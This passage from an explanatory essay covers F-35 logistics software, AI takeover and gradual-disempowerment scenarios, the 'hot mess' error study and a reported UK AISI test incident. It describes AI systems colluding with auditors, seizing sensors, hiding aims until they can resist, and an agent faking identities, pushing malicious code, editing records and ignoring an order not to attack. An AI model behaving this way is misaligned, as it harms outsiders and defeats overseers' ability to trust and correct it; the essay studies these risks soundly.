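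But some users told GAO that people who override false warnings every day may eventually override a true one. Parasuraman and Riley call this neglect of automation "disuse" and name false alarms as a common cause. Disuse is the opposite of automation bias but can be just as dangerous. One commander generally made maintainers fix the data before a flight, but said that in a war the squadron would fly without waiting for the fix.

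### What the workarounds cost

Because they didn't trust ALIS, crews kept their own spreadsheets of inspection deadlines and aircraft performance. Users at one base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of three to five people. An Air Force base had 20 people working full time as "ALIS Expeditors", who followed up problems and pressed the contractor to solve them, although the designers had promised that ALIS would reduce the number of support staff.

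When crews couldn't solve a problem, they sent a request to the contractor and sometimes waited months for an answer. They couldn't search other squadrons' requests, so several bases might be waiting for the solution to the same problem. At one base, unresolved requests, mostly about parts records, kept jets idle for a total of 9,262 hours in a year, equivalent to losing one jet for slightly more than a year.

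GAO gives that loss as 9% of possible flight hours. Another base lost 16,221 hours, but only 2% of its possible hours. If "possible" means every hour of the year, these figures imply about 12 jets at the first base and about 90 at the second, so the first lost many more hours per jet. Neither figure includes the hours people spent on workarounds.

Nobody knows the total cost of ALIS. The Pentagon once estimated it at about $17 billion, but GAO found the estimate not fully credible because officials hadn't tested how much it depended on their assumptions. The F-35 programme office couldn't say how much it had already spent. It also recorded jets grounded by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems, so its records didn't show how often the software was the cause.

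### The slow replacement

Since January 2020 the Pentagon has been turning ALIS into the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 JPO Finishes First Phase in Overhauling Logistics System* (2022) reports that technicians installed the first 14 sets of hardware between July 2021 and January 2022. The Air Force had planned to start fielding the software in 2023, but the date slipped to 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025*.

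A set of old servers could weigh more than 800 pounds, while the new hardware fits into two cases that weigh about 140 pounds together and runs the ALIS software about twice as fast, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026). The article also reports a $47.6 million order for more work on the change, due to finish in December 2026.

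Running old software on a faster computer doesn't fill in missing records, however. The Pentagon's testing office still called ODIN "the system replacing ALIS" in its review of fiscal 2025, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. The review found that the reliability figures make the jet look more reliable than it is because they miss many in-flight resets of its mission systems. Pilots sometimes have to do these resets, which could be disastrous in combat, but ALIS can't log them automatically and pilots under-report them.

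In 2014, GAO asked the Pentagon to define how well ALIS should perform. The Pentagon documented performance measures for ODIN in April 2026, according to GAO's follow-up page.

Meanwhile, GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. ALIS probably explains little of this decline. The programme office's own review blamed too few spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion, among other things. The office's head, General Masiello, told senators that the support system suited about 700 to 800 jets, while more than 1,300 were operating worldwide, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026).

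The logistics system also can't issue a part that nobody can find. GAO's *F-35 Program* puts the number of F-35 parts at 26 million, worth about $31 billion. D'Urso (2026), in *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts*, reports that more than 17,000 of them, worth at least $1.3 billion, were missing from the Pentagon's official property records. That is fewer than one part in a thousand, but the unrecorded parts are worth about $76,000 each on average, against $1,200 for all parts. They aren't necessarily lost. A GAO spokesperson said some may be in repair or in transit, and the contractors usually had their own records, according to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*.

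These records matter more as the Pentagon prepares to spend an extra $7.3 billion on spares and other material. GAO warns that without an accurate count, officials may buy parts they already own. Software that placed orders automatically could repeat that mistake thousands of times before anyone checked the stock. But people make ordering mistakes too. Programme officials said maintainers would wait until parts ran out, although they had data that could have predicted when to order more.

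### Planning submarines in ten minutes

AI is also helping to plan weapons production. In December 2025 the US Navy announced that it would spend up to $448 million on Ship OS, a shipbuilding system based on software from Palantir, the company behind Maven. The project began with submarines. The software combines data that shipyards and suppliers keep in separate systems and looks for bottlenecks, such as an overdue valve that will hold up several later jobs.

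According to the Navy, a trial at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat cut the work of planning a schedule from 160 hours to less than ten minutes, and material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard that had taken weeks took less than an hour. These figures come from the customer that chose the software. They measure how quickly people finish paperwork, and a submarine can still be late if the yard has too few welders.

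People still make the main decisions: Congress and the Navy decide how many submarines to buy, managers decide whether to follow a schedule, and engineers are responsible for the boat's safety. Ship OS is therefore a decision-support system, like Maven. But a planner who spends 160 hours on a schedule learns why one job has to come before another. Someone who receives the schedule after ten minutes may not know enough to notice a bad one, unless the yard uses some of the time it saves to check.

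### Christiano: getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this sort of help could go wrong on a much larger scale. In his account, people train AI to improve whatever they can measure, because measured results are easy to reward. Companies use it to raise profits, and police forces use it to lower reported crime. At first the numbers get better because things really are improving.

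Later it becomes easier to improve the number than what it measures. A company can raise profits by manipulating its customers, and a police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. People notice some of this and choose better measures. But society grows too complicated for them to fix the measures unaided, so they use AI for that too, and train that AI on other measures. Eventually people have little influence over where society is going, though they may lose it too gradually to say when.

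The first steps don't need AI. GAO found that between 2020 and 2023, the F-35 programme paid contractors bonuses for readiness levels below what the armed services required. The contractors didn't need to cheat, because the programme had set the wrong target. Even simple measures can confuse people. At the Senate hearing, a senator compared GAO's figure of 25% with the programme's 56%, and Masiello had to explain that the 56% was for jets able to do at least one mission, rather than every mission. The Marine Corps had also accepted six new F-35s without radars because the new radar model wasn't ready. These jets count as deliveries, but a commander can't use them like other F-35s.

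People could argue about these numbers because they understood what an F-35 was for. Christiano worries about a time when people no longer understand the machines well enough to have such arguments.

The second half of his essay depends on a different kind of error. Developers search through huge numbers of possible programs for ones that score well, and some of these may happen to seek influence. Such a program would behave well while people could still replace it. A war or natural disaster might cause several automated systems to fail together, and some would stop cooperating because nobody could punish them any more. This is closer to a plot because each program has its own hidden aim, but the programs don't need to have agreed on anything beforehand.

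### Factories with perfect reports

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) gives industry and defence a larger role. AI systems run factories, design the robots inside them and help investors choose which firms to fund. Other systems advise the Pentagon on which drones to buy, and control those drones in battles too fast for people. The economy booms, and most people's lives get better.

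In one small failure, an automated factory colludes with the automated auditors that assess its output, because the auditors benefit from recommending its expansion. Customers soon find the defects, and people tighten the audits. Each such correction works for a while, but it also rewards systems whose faults don't show up in any report, and people rely more and more on other machines to check whether the reports are true.

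In the end the machines take control of the sensors and data that people use to judge them. From then on every report is excellent, because the machines themselves produce the reports they were trained to get. The machines stop or kill people who try to intervene, since intervention might lead to a bad report.

That last stage is a revolt in the sense used here, although the aim behind it comes from a misspecified objective. It also doesn't require the systems to conspire. If thousands of them have learned to value good reports, they all have a reason to seize the sensors at the same time, just as depositors can start a bank run without coordinating.

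Christiano called the story unusually bleak. He wrote that its technical problem was somewhat harder, and its outcome worse, than he expected, even though society handled AI more competently than he expected. People in the story keep finding and correcting faults, but they have no check that is independent of the machines.

### Critch: an economy that needs no one

Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher, published the production web scenario a week earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software is so good that it gradually replaces the managers, including chief executives. Firms that keep people in charge make deals more slowly and start to fall behind.

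Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another. Together they can make everything they need, so they no longer depend on firms run by people. They have learned to pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share by imitating human executives, though not exactly.

Boards ask what their companies are doing and can't understand the answer. Governments worry, but goods are cheap and no country wants to lose the benefits. By the time people are certain that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, the firms are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The firms keep using up land, water and eventually oxygen, until humans can't survive.

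No machine has to hate people or deceive them for this to happen. Competition does most of the work. Suppose that half the firms in an industry have people review their decisions and grow by 20% a year, while the other half don't and grow by 30%. After ten years the careful firms have grown to 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2 times their original size and the others to 1.3¹⁰ = 13.8 times. The careful firms' share of the industry is

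6.2 / (6.2 + 13.8) = 0.31, or 31%.

After twenty years, much less of the industry has review (17%), although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is wise.

An owner who shuts down one firm changes little, because competitors take over its customers. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning the result stays roughly the same whichever firms or machines take part. Unlike the factories in "Autofac", which would not accept an order to stop, each firm in the production web might obey one, but the web would still continue.

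### Kulveit: governments that no longer need their people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), extend the argument from firms to governments and culture. They point out that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to run its offices, and soldiers and police to enforce its orders. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, a ruler will struggle to govern, even where elections mean little.

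AI could remove a government's dependence on its citizens without anyone planning it. Firms replace workers because machines are cheaper, and the government taxes the firms instead of the workers. It automates its offices to save money and its army to keep up with other countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that are funded by oil and can neglect their citizens.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. It collects 30, and 18 of that, or 60%, comes from wages. After automation, the economy produces 300, but wages are only 15. The government now collects 90, and 4.5 of that, or 5%, comes from wages. It could afford to treat people generously, but a strike would no longer threaten its income.

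Voters might demand that the government protect them from powerful firms, but the firms can pay for persuasive media and lobbying, and a government that relies on those firms for money has less reason to listen to voters.

A serious objection is that people would still have the vote. Governments court pensioners, even though plenty of them don't work or fight. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves. It is much less clear how long a government would keep its promises if it no longer depended on people to work or fight.

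### AI 2027: factories as part of a plan

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings. In both, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, while China tries to catch up. Flawed training gives one model, Agent-4, aims that differ from the company's. Agent-4 is capable enough to hide this and starts planning to design a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims.

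An older model that monitors Agent-4 helps the company's researchers find evidence of the deception. An oversight committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. In one ending, the committee slows down, investigates, and replaces Agent-4 with safer models. In the other, it keeps using Agent-4 because China is only months behind.

If the committee carries on, the successor, Agent-5, makes itself useful and gains officials' trust. It uses the Chinese threat to argue for a rapid military build-up. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI designs robots and robots build more factories. The rival AIs later arrange a peace treaty and jointly design a replacement for themselves that really serves them rather than either country. In 2030, with an economy that can run without people, the replacement kills almost everyone with biological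 weapons and hunts down survivors with drones.

This is a deliberate takeover, and it requires the automated factories because an AI that depends on people for electricity and chips would lose both if it got rid of them. But the plot would have failed without human competition, because the committee had evidence against Agent-4 and continued anyway.

| Scenario | What starts it | Why people don't stop it | Is there a plot? |
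|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2019, measures | Targets that only roughly match what people want | The numbers look good, and the world becomes too complicated | No |
| Christiano 2019, influence | Training that happens to produce influence-seeking programs | The programs behave well until a crisis | Hidden aims, but no joint plan |
| Christiano 2021 | Rewards based on sensors and reports | Machines control the reports and the defences | Only a shared incentive, near the end |
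| Critch | Competition, with slightly wrong aims | Other firms replace any that stops | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition to replace human work | Institutions no longer need people | No |
| *AI 2027* | A training error | The AI hides its aims, and leaders fear China | Yes |

### Could people step in?

Owners, regulators and customers can all interfere with an industry that harms them, and the scenarios require most of these checks to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone isn't a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the machines, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They also ask for separate evidence for each step from an initial failure to a catastrophe.

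The F-35 at first seems an encouraging example, because its logistics software, ALIS, did nothing to stop people from overriding or replacing it. Pilots and mechanics complained about it, squadron leaders overrode it, auditors investigated, and the Pentagon ordered a replacement.

Even so, the system's owner had surprisingly little control over it. GAO reported in 2020 that officials had trouble getting ALIS's source code from Lockheed Martin, although they would need it to lead the redesign themselves. Nobody could just switch ALIS off, because more than 400 jets already relied on it. Nearly twelve years passed between GAO's first request for performance measures and its acceptance of them. A correction that slow is good enough only if the problem also grows slowly, and an industry that doubled in size every year would grow about 3,000-fold in that period. No real industry has grown this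 fast, and new factories need land, power and permits, which would give people more time than some of the scenarios allow.

Unlike a single owner, regulators can make every firm follow the same rule. If all the firms in the earlier example had to keep human review, the careful half would lose nothing to the other half. Critch replies that countries also compete, and one that slows its firms may lose trade or even a war. This is a good reason to expect weak rules, but not a complete lack of them, since governments often accept some economic loss to avoid a danger they can see. The reply from Kulveit and colleagues is harder to answer because in their scenario the regulator itself gradually stops needing the public, so a government would have to act while it still depended on its voters.

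Customers have less power, because a boycott that would hurt a firm selling to households barely affects one that sells steel to other automated firms. Legally, all this production must eventually benefit somebody, at least the shareholders. But firms can reinvest their profits for decades, and Critch's firms have learned to value size and market share for their own sake.

The best objection to Critch is that people would have AI working for them too. Christiano made roughly this point in the discussion below Critch's essay. If the AI running each firm served the firm's owners, they could ask it where the economy was heading and get an honest answer. They could also have it negotiate with other owners for a joint slowdown. An AI that carries on until its owners die isn't serving them, so on this view the production web is mainly a failure to build AI that does what its owners want.

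Christiano seems right about the information, since boards with trustworthy AI advisers wouldn't stay baffled for long. He is less convincing about the bargaining, because faithful advisers don't guarantee a good agreement. Two companies with excellent, honest lawyers can still ruin each other in court, and thousands of owners in rival countries would find it much harder to agree.

How useful AI help is also depends on whether people can trust the helper. In Christiano's 2021 story, the auditors have the same incentives as the factories they inspect, so adding more auditors achieves little. It would help to reward some auditors for finding defects that customers later confirm, and to train them separately from the factories' own software. In *AI 2027*, the helper works as intended, but the leaders decide that acting on its findings would be too risky.

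The early steps in these scenarios are much more convincing than the late ones. Organisations already reward the wrong measures and depend on software that they can't quickly replace. The step from there to extinction has far less support. Critch's version requires people to tolerate losing their farmland and drinking water, and every government to fail to protect them. *AI 2027* requires a hidden aim that survives years of scrutiny.

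Owners can at least test how dependent they have become on these systems. In 2018 GAO recommended that the Pentagon operate F-35s for extended periods without a connection to ALIS, to see what would go wrong. The Pentagon agreed, but by December 2019 it still hadn't worked out how long the jets could safely fly that way. A shipyard could similarly work without its planning software for a week, while it still employs people who can draw up a schedule.

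## Experiments on whether AI systems fail at random or pursue wrong goals

Researchers can't test automated industry on a whole economy, but they can test how existing AI systems fail. Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. In January, researchers reported that language models' mistakes become less consistent as tasks get longer. In July, an AI agent in a British government test persistently attacked a real, unrelated software project.

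### Two predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that capable AI will resist correction. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on its training tasks, rather than by writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good results. Training on hard tasks also rewards systems that keep going and find ways around obstacles. A system that becomes very good at this will therefore probably pursue something its developers didn't intend. Being switched off or retrained would stop it from achieving that goal, just as Stuart Russell's robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough system to work this out and behave well until it could resist successfully.

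This argument covers almost any aim, but a system that wanted above all to do what its operators currently wish would accept correction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody knows how to train such a system reliably, not that it is impossible.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the opposite in 2023 with his "hot mess" theory. He observed that clever people and large organisations seldom pursue one goal consistently, and suggested that AI would also become harder to describe by a single goal as it became more intelligent. He asked separate groups of people to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent by one group tended to be ranked as less coherent by another. The rankings are evidence of people's opinions, and they may partly reflect how complicated something's goals are, since a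 thermostat, for example, looks very coherent because it has only one thing to do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect accidents, but they reason more from how people adopt technology than from how machines work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A machine that took its orders absurdly literally would fail those early jobs. Some accidents will still happen, as with other technologies, but people can limit them with familiar precautions such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

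The two sides disagree most about whether small failures give warning of large ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an army that first tries its agents on parts orders will find most of the dangerous faults there. Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that the most dangerous system would pass such a trial because it would recognise that it was being tested.

### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to turn part of this dispute into a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They used a standard way of dividing a system's error into two parts:

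error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the target and the average result. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around that average.

Suppose a gun fires twice at a target located at 0 on a line. If both shots land at 3, the average is 3, so bias squared is 9, and the variance is 0 because the shots don't differ. If the shots land at 3 and −3, the average is 0, so there is no bias, and the variance is 9. The total error is 9 in both cases, but an engineer would suspect a misaligned sight in the first case and a loose barrel in the second.

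Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

| Shots | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The gun in the last row is much more accurate than the one in the top row, but its errors are more incoherent. Incoherence measures the kind of errors a system makes, not how many, so a system can become safer and more incoherent at the same time.

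Hägele and colleagues expect a system that competently pursues a wrong goal to err in the same direction every time, like the gun with the bad sight, while the errors of a "hot mess", a system that fails at random, should vary in direction.

### Longer tasks, less consistent mistakes

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. All were current in summer 2025 and are now well behind the best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software that had to pass automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of distances. Two other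 versions gave similar results.

In every model and task measured, errors became more incoherent as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to survive, at least in that model, though its answers don't show what it would do if someone really disconnected it.

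Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might have explained the result. To check this, the researchers compared the model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

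Averaging several answers reduces their scatter but not any error they all share. If a system's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 8, averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence falls from 0.89 to 0.5. A targeting program could classify an object eight times before firing and average the results, but averaging can't correct a strike after launch.

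Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal that nobody trained it for. In their summary, they imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers make an exception for misspecified objectives, like that of Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone. A more capable model will get better at earning a badly chosen score, and the resulting bias will remain after other errors shrink. The researchers therefore want more work on misspecified objectives.

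### What does a wrong answer say about an aim?

A model that gets the same chemistry question wrong every time probably has a false belief or lacks the skill to answer it. Critics of the study objected that measuring error-incoherence can't distinguish such a model from one with a harmful aim, because both make consistent errors.

In the software repairs, a test can be scored 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails, with 1 as the target. If the code passes in 90% of attempts, bias squared is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. If the code never passes, the error-incoherence is 0. For a single test, the measure equals the pass rate, so a model that finds the test impossible looks as coherent as one that fails it on purpose.

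The researchers replied that a deceptive AI would still show up as bias, since it would keep producing an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the test gives the AI a reason to act on its aim. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to behave well during tests, which would leave no harmful outcomes to measure.

The result also depends on what the researchers score. Hamilton's drone might kill its operator in one run and destroy the communication tower in the next. Researchers would find it incoherent if they scored its actions, but consistent if they scored whether the vetoes stopped. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because choosing an answer is the whole task, but that also makes them a poor model of a long operation with many routes to the same end.

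Another objection is that the greater scatter in long attempts may come partly from the questions. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can support several, so any reasoner might show the same pattern. Hägele and colleagues didn't test a mechanism, so their data can't rule this out. The practical finding would still hold, because an operator would still get mistakes that are less consistent from longer reasoning.

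Critics also accused the researchers of overstating the effect of size. The researchers defended most of the paper but revised their summary to call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They also accepted that the word "incoherence" on its own had misled people, because it can mean making many errors or losing track within one attempt, neither of which they had measured.

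The single number may also combine failures that need different repairs. An agent may read a safety instruction and lose track of it a thousand steps later, never look for the fact that would have shown the danger, or have that fact and act badly anyway. One way to tell these failures apart is to supply the missing information just before the harmful step and see whether the behaviour changes. British researchers later ran a very similar test for a different reason.

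### An attack on a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how well AI agents could break into computer networks. In each run, it gave an agent a simulated network and asked it to find a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to find out the most the models could do.

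According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by submitting a malicious change to a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

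The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no evidence of resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

### Telling the agent that its target was real

An innocent explanation is that the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it called the people it was deceiving "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the attack without internet access.

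An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its progress because the full record becomes too long for it to process. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change and removed wording describing real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some replays the agent continued its task, and in others the researchers asked it about the maintainer.

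With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it attacked as often as before. With all 16 statements, it attacked in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The order worked in the other 22, whereas facts about the victim had not worked at all. With so few replays, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally come from the developer or user, and might then have more force than a line in the agent's own notes.

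These replays make it unlikely that the agent had forgotten a fact or failed to look for one, because the facts were in its summary. Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they would have said, if asked, that attacking would hurt someone.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that he used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. Another was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so he could not be an outsider. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the attack continue, and they call this "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is suspicious, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have found it harder to recognise invalid arguments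 that he was.

### Rival explanations

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. Agents are probably more likely to use forbidden methods when a task is hard or impossible. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the bad instructions can't fully explain its behaviour.

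The replays were also simulations, and a model may attack in a simulation because it correctly believes that no real person is there. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 other invented scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. However, in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was receiving were fake, so its 32% rate is weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. Mythos 5 rarely reached that conclusion, and more often treated the internet services it was using as real than as simulated.

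Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation based on training. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, they may also reward it for reasoning its way to whatever conclusion lets it finish. They admit that their evidence is indirect, since they couldn't see how the companies trained the models. Anthropic reached a similar view of some of its own earlier incidents, in which it found "biased reasoning" about whether the internet was real and "recklessness" in pursuing narrow tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also blames poor operational security.

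Newer Claude models attacked far less in AISI's scenarios, but training may not have fixed the problem. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of attempts, while its successors did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Comparing the models in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect a test, would help settle this.

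The agent does not seem to have revolted. Its aim, solving the challenge, was the one AISI had given it. It persisted against a maintainer who refused its code, but he was a victim, not its operator. Nothing suggests that it resisted when its actual operators stopped the runs. The three replays in which it ignored an order not to attack come closest to revolt in the sense used here, because it continued with a method it had been told to abandon. Even these are far from what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, a machine that would work to prevent its own shutdown.

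### How one agent can look both random and consistent

The two results fit together better than they first appear to. Score a run 1 if Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action and 0 if it didn't, with 0 as the target. In AISI's original test it did so in 9 of 43 runs, an average of 0.209:

bias² = 0.209² = 0.044

variance = 0.209 × 0.791 = 0.165

error-incoherence = 0.165 / 0.209 = 0.79

By this measure, the behaviour was mostly random. But in the 25 replays with all 16 statements, the agent attacked every time, so its error-incoherence was 0. The replays began when an attack was already under way, which probably explains much of the difference. Chance seems to have played a large part in whether a run turned into an attack, and a much smaller part in whether the agent continued the attack.

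So failures that look random across many runs can still be purposeful within a single run. This makes Hägele and colleagues' data weaker evidence for their conclusion about industrial accidents. It doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though, because nothing in AISI's test shows an aim that lasted from one task to the next.

### Consequences for weapons and factories

Neither result is very relevant to the detectors in today's attack drones. A detector given the same image twice will normally produce the same output, so its errors are consistent even though it isn't pursuing a goal. Both results are more relevant to agents that plan over many steps, such as those in the Pentagon's AI strategy.

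Inconsistent failures are hard to catch in trials. Suppose that a planning agent makes a disastrous choice in one run out of 500. The chance that it gets through 100 trials without doing so is

0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.82, or 82%.

An army that then used the agent 10,000 times a year should expect 20 disasters. It could catch many of these by running the agent several times on each problem and sending the cases where the runs disagreed to a person, if that person had time to review them.

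In a factory, consistent errors can be worse than random ones. If purchasing software places 1,000 orders and each is typically 10 parts too high or too low at random, the errors largely cancel, leaving the total off by about 10 × √1,000 = 316 parts. If every order is 3 parts too high, the warehouse ends up with 3,000 extra. Wrong air strikes don't cancel, because sparing one building doesn't make up for destroying another.

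AISI's replays raise a more specific worry about weapons. An agent might be halfway through planning a strike when someone enters a note that the building has become a school, as an analyst did for Minab in 2019. If an officer asks about the note, the agent may answer sensibly and still continue with the strike. A separate program that blocks strikes on listed schools, and that the agent cannot change, would be safer. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they studied only cyber challenges and can't say how far their findings extend to other work, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with military planning software before anyone relies on such an agent.

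More broadly, AISI (2026) says the incident is worth studying because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. An industrial agent told to find a scarce valve could deceive a supplier much as Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer, although nobody has reported such a case from a factory. The maintainer stopped the attack because he could read the proposed change and refuse it. Lavender's reviewers had much less chance to check and refuse a name because they had 20 seconds for each one.

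### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons and could change their ratings. The rounds took place in late 2025, so the experts had not seen the Hot Mess study or the AISI incident.

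If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards, and one of these was weapons and cyberattacks.

These figures shouldn't be treated as separate forecasts, because the categories overlap a great deal. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%, but the panel wasn't necessarily predicting that. The researchers describe the numbers as summaries of belief and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

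The survey's headline results also don't show which prediction the experts favour. Of the five most severe risks, they gave "dangerous capabilities" the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%. But that category includes misuse by people, AI with the wrong aims and plain system failure, so an expert who fears revolt and one who fears accidents could both have rated it highly. The narrower category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, including by deploying autonomous weapons, so the machine may be doing what they want. "Competitive dynamics", which tied with dangerous capabilities for average severity, is also mainly about people, since it refers to companies and states that release unsafe systems to stay ahead of their rivals.

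## Rules for autonomous weapons and the failures they anticipate

Most government safeguards for autonomous weapons address failures caused by error, bad data or a lost signal. They give less protection against a weapon that resists its operators or carries out a harmful order, and they barely cover automated supply and production.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2012 version gave an open-ended list of possible causes of failure. The Federation of American Scientists quoted several, including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. None of these involves a weapon pursuing an aim of its own.

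The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic mode can meet that standard without approving each shot or seeing any of the targets.

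Before a weapon enters service, it must work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request input from an operator. The Russian drones that reportedly lost their guidance over Kyiv and hit "anywhere" would have failed this requirement. Operators also need a screen they can readily understand and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

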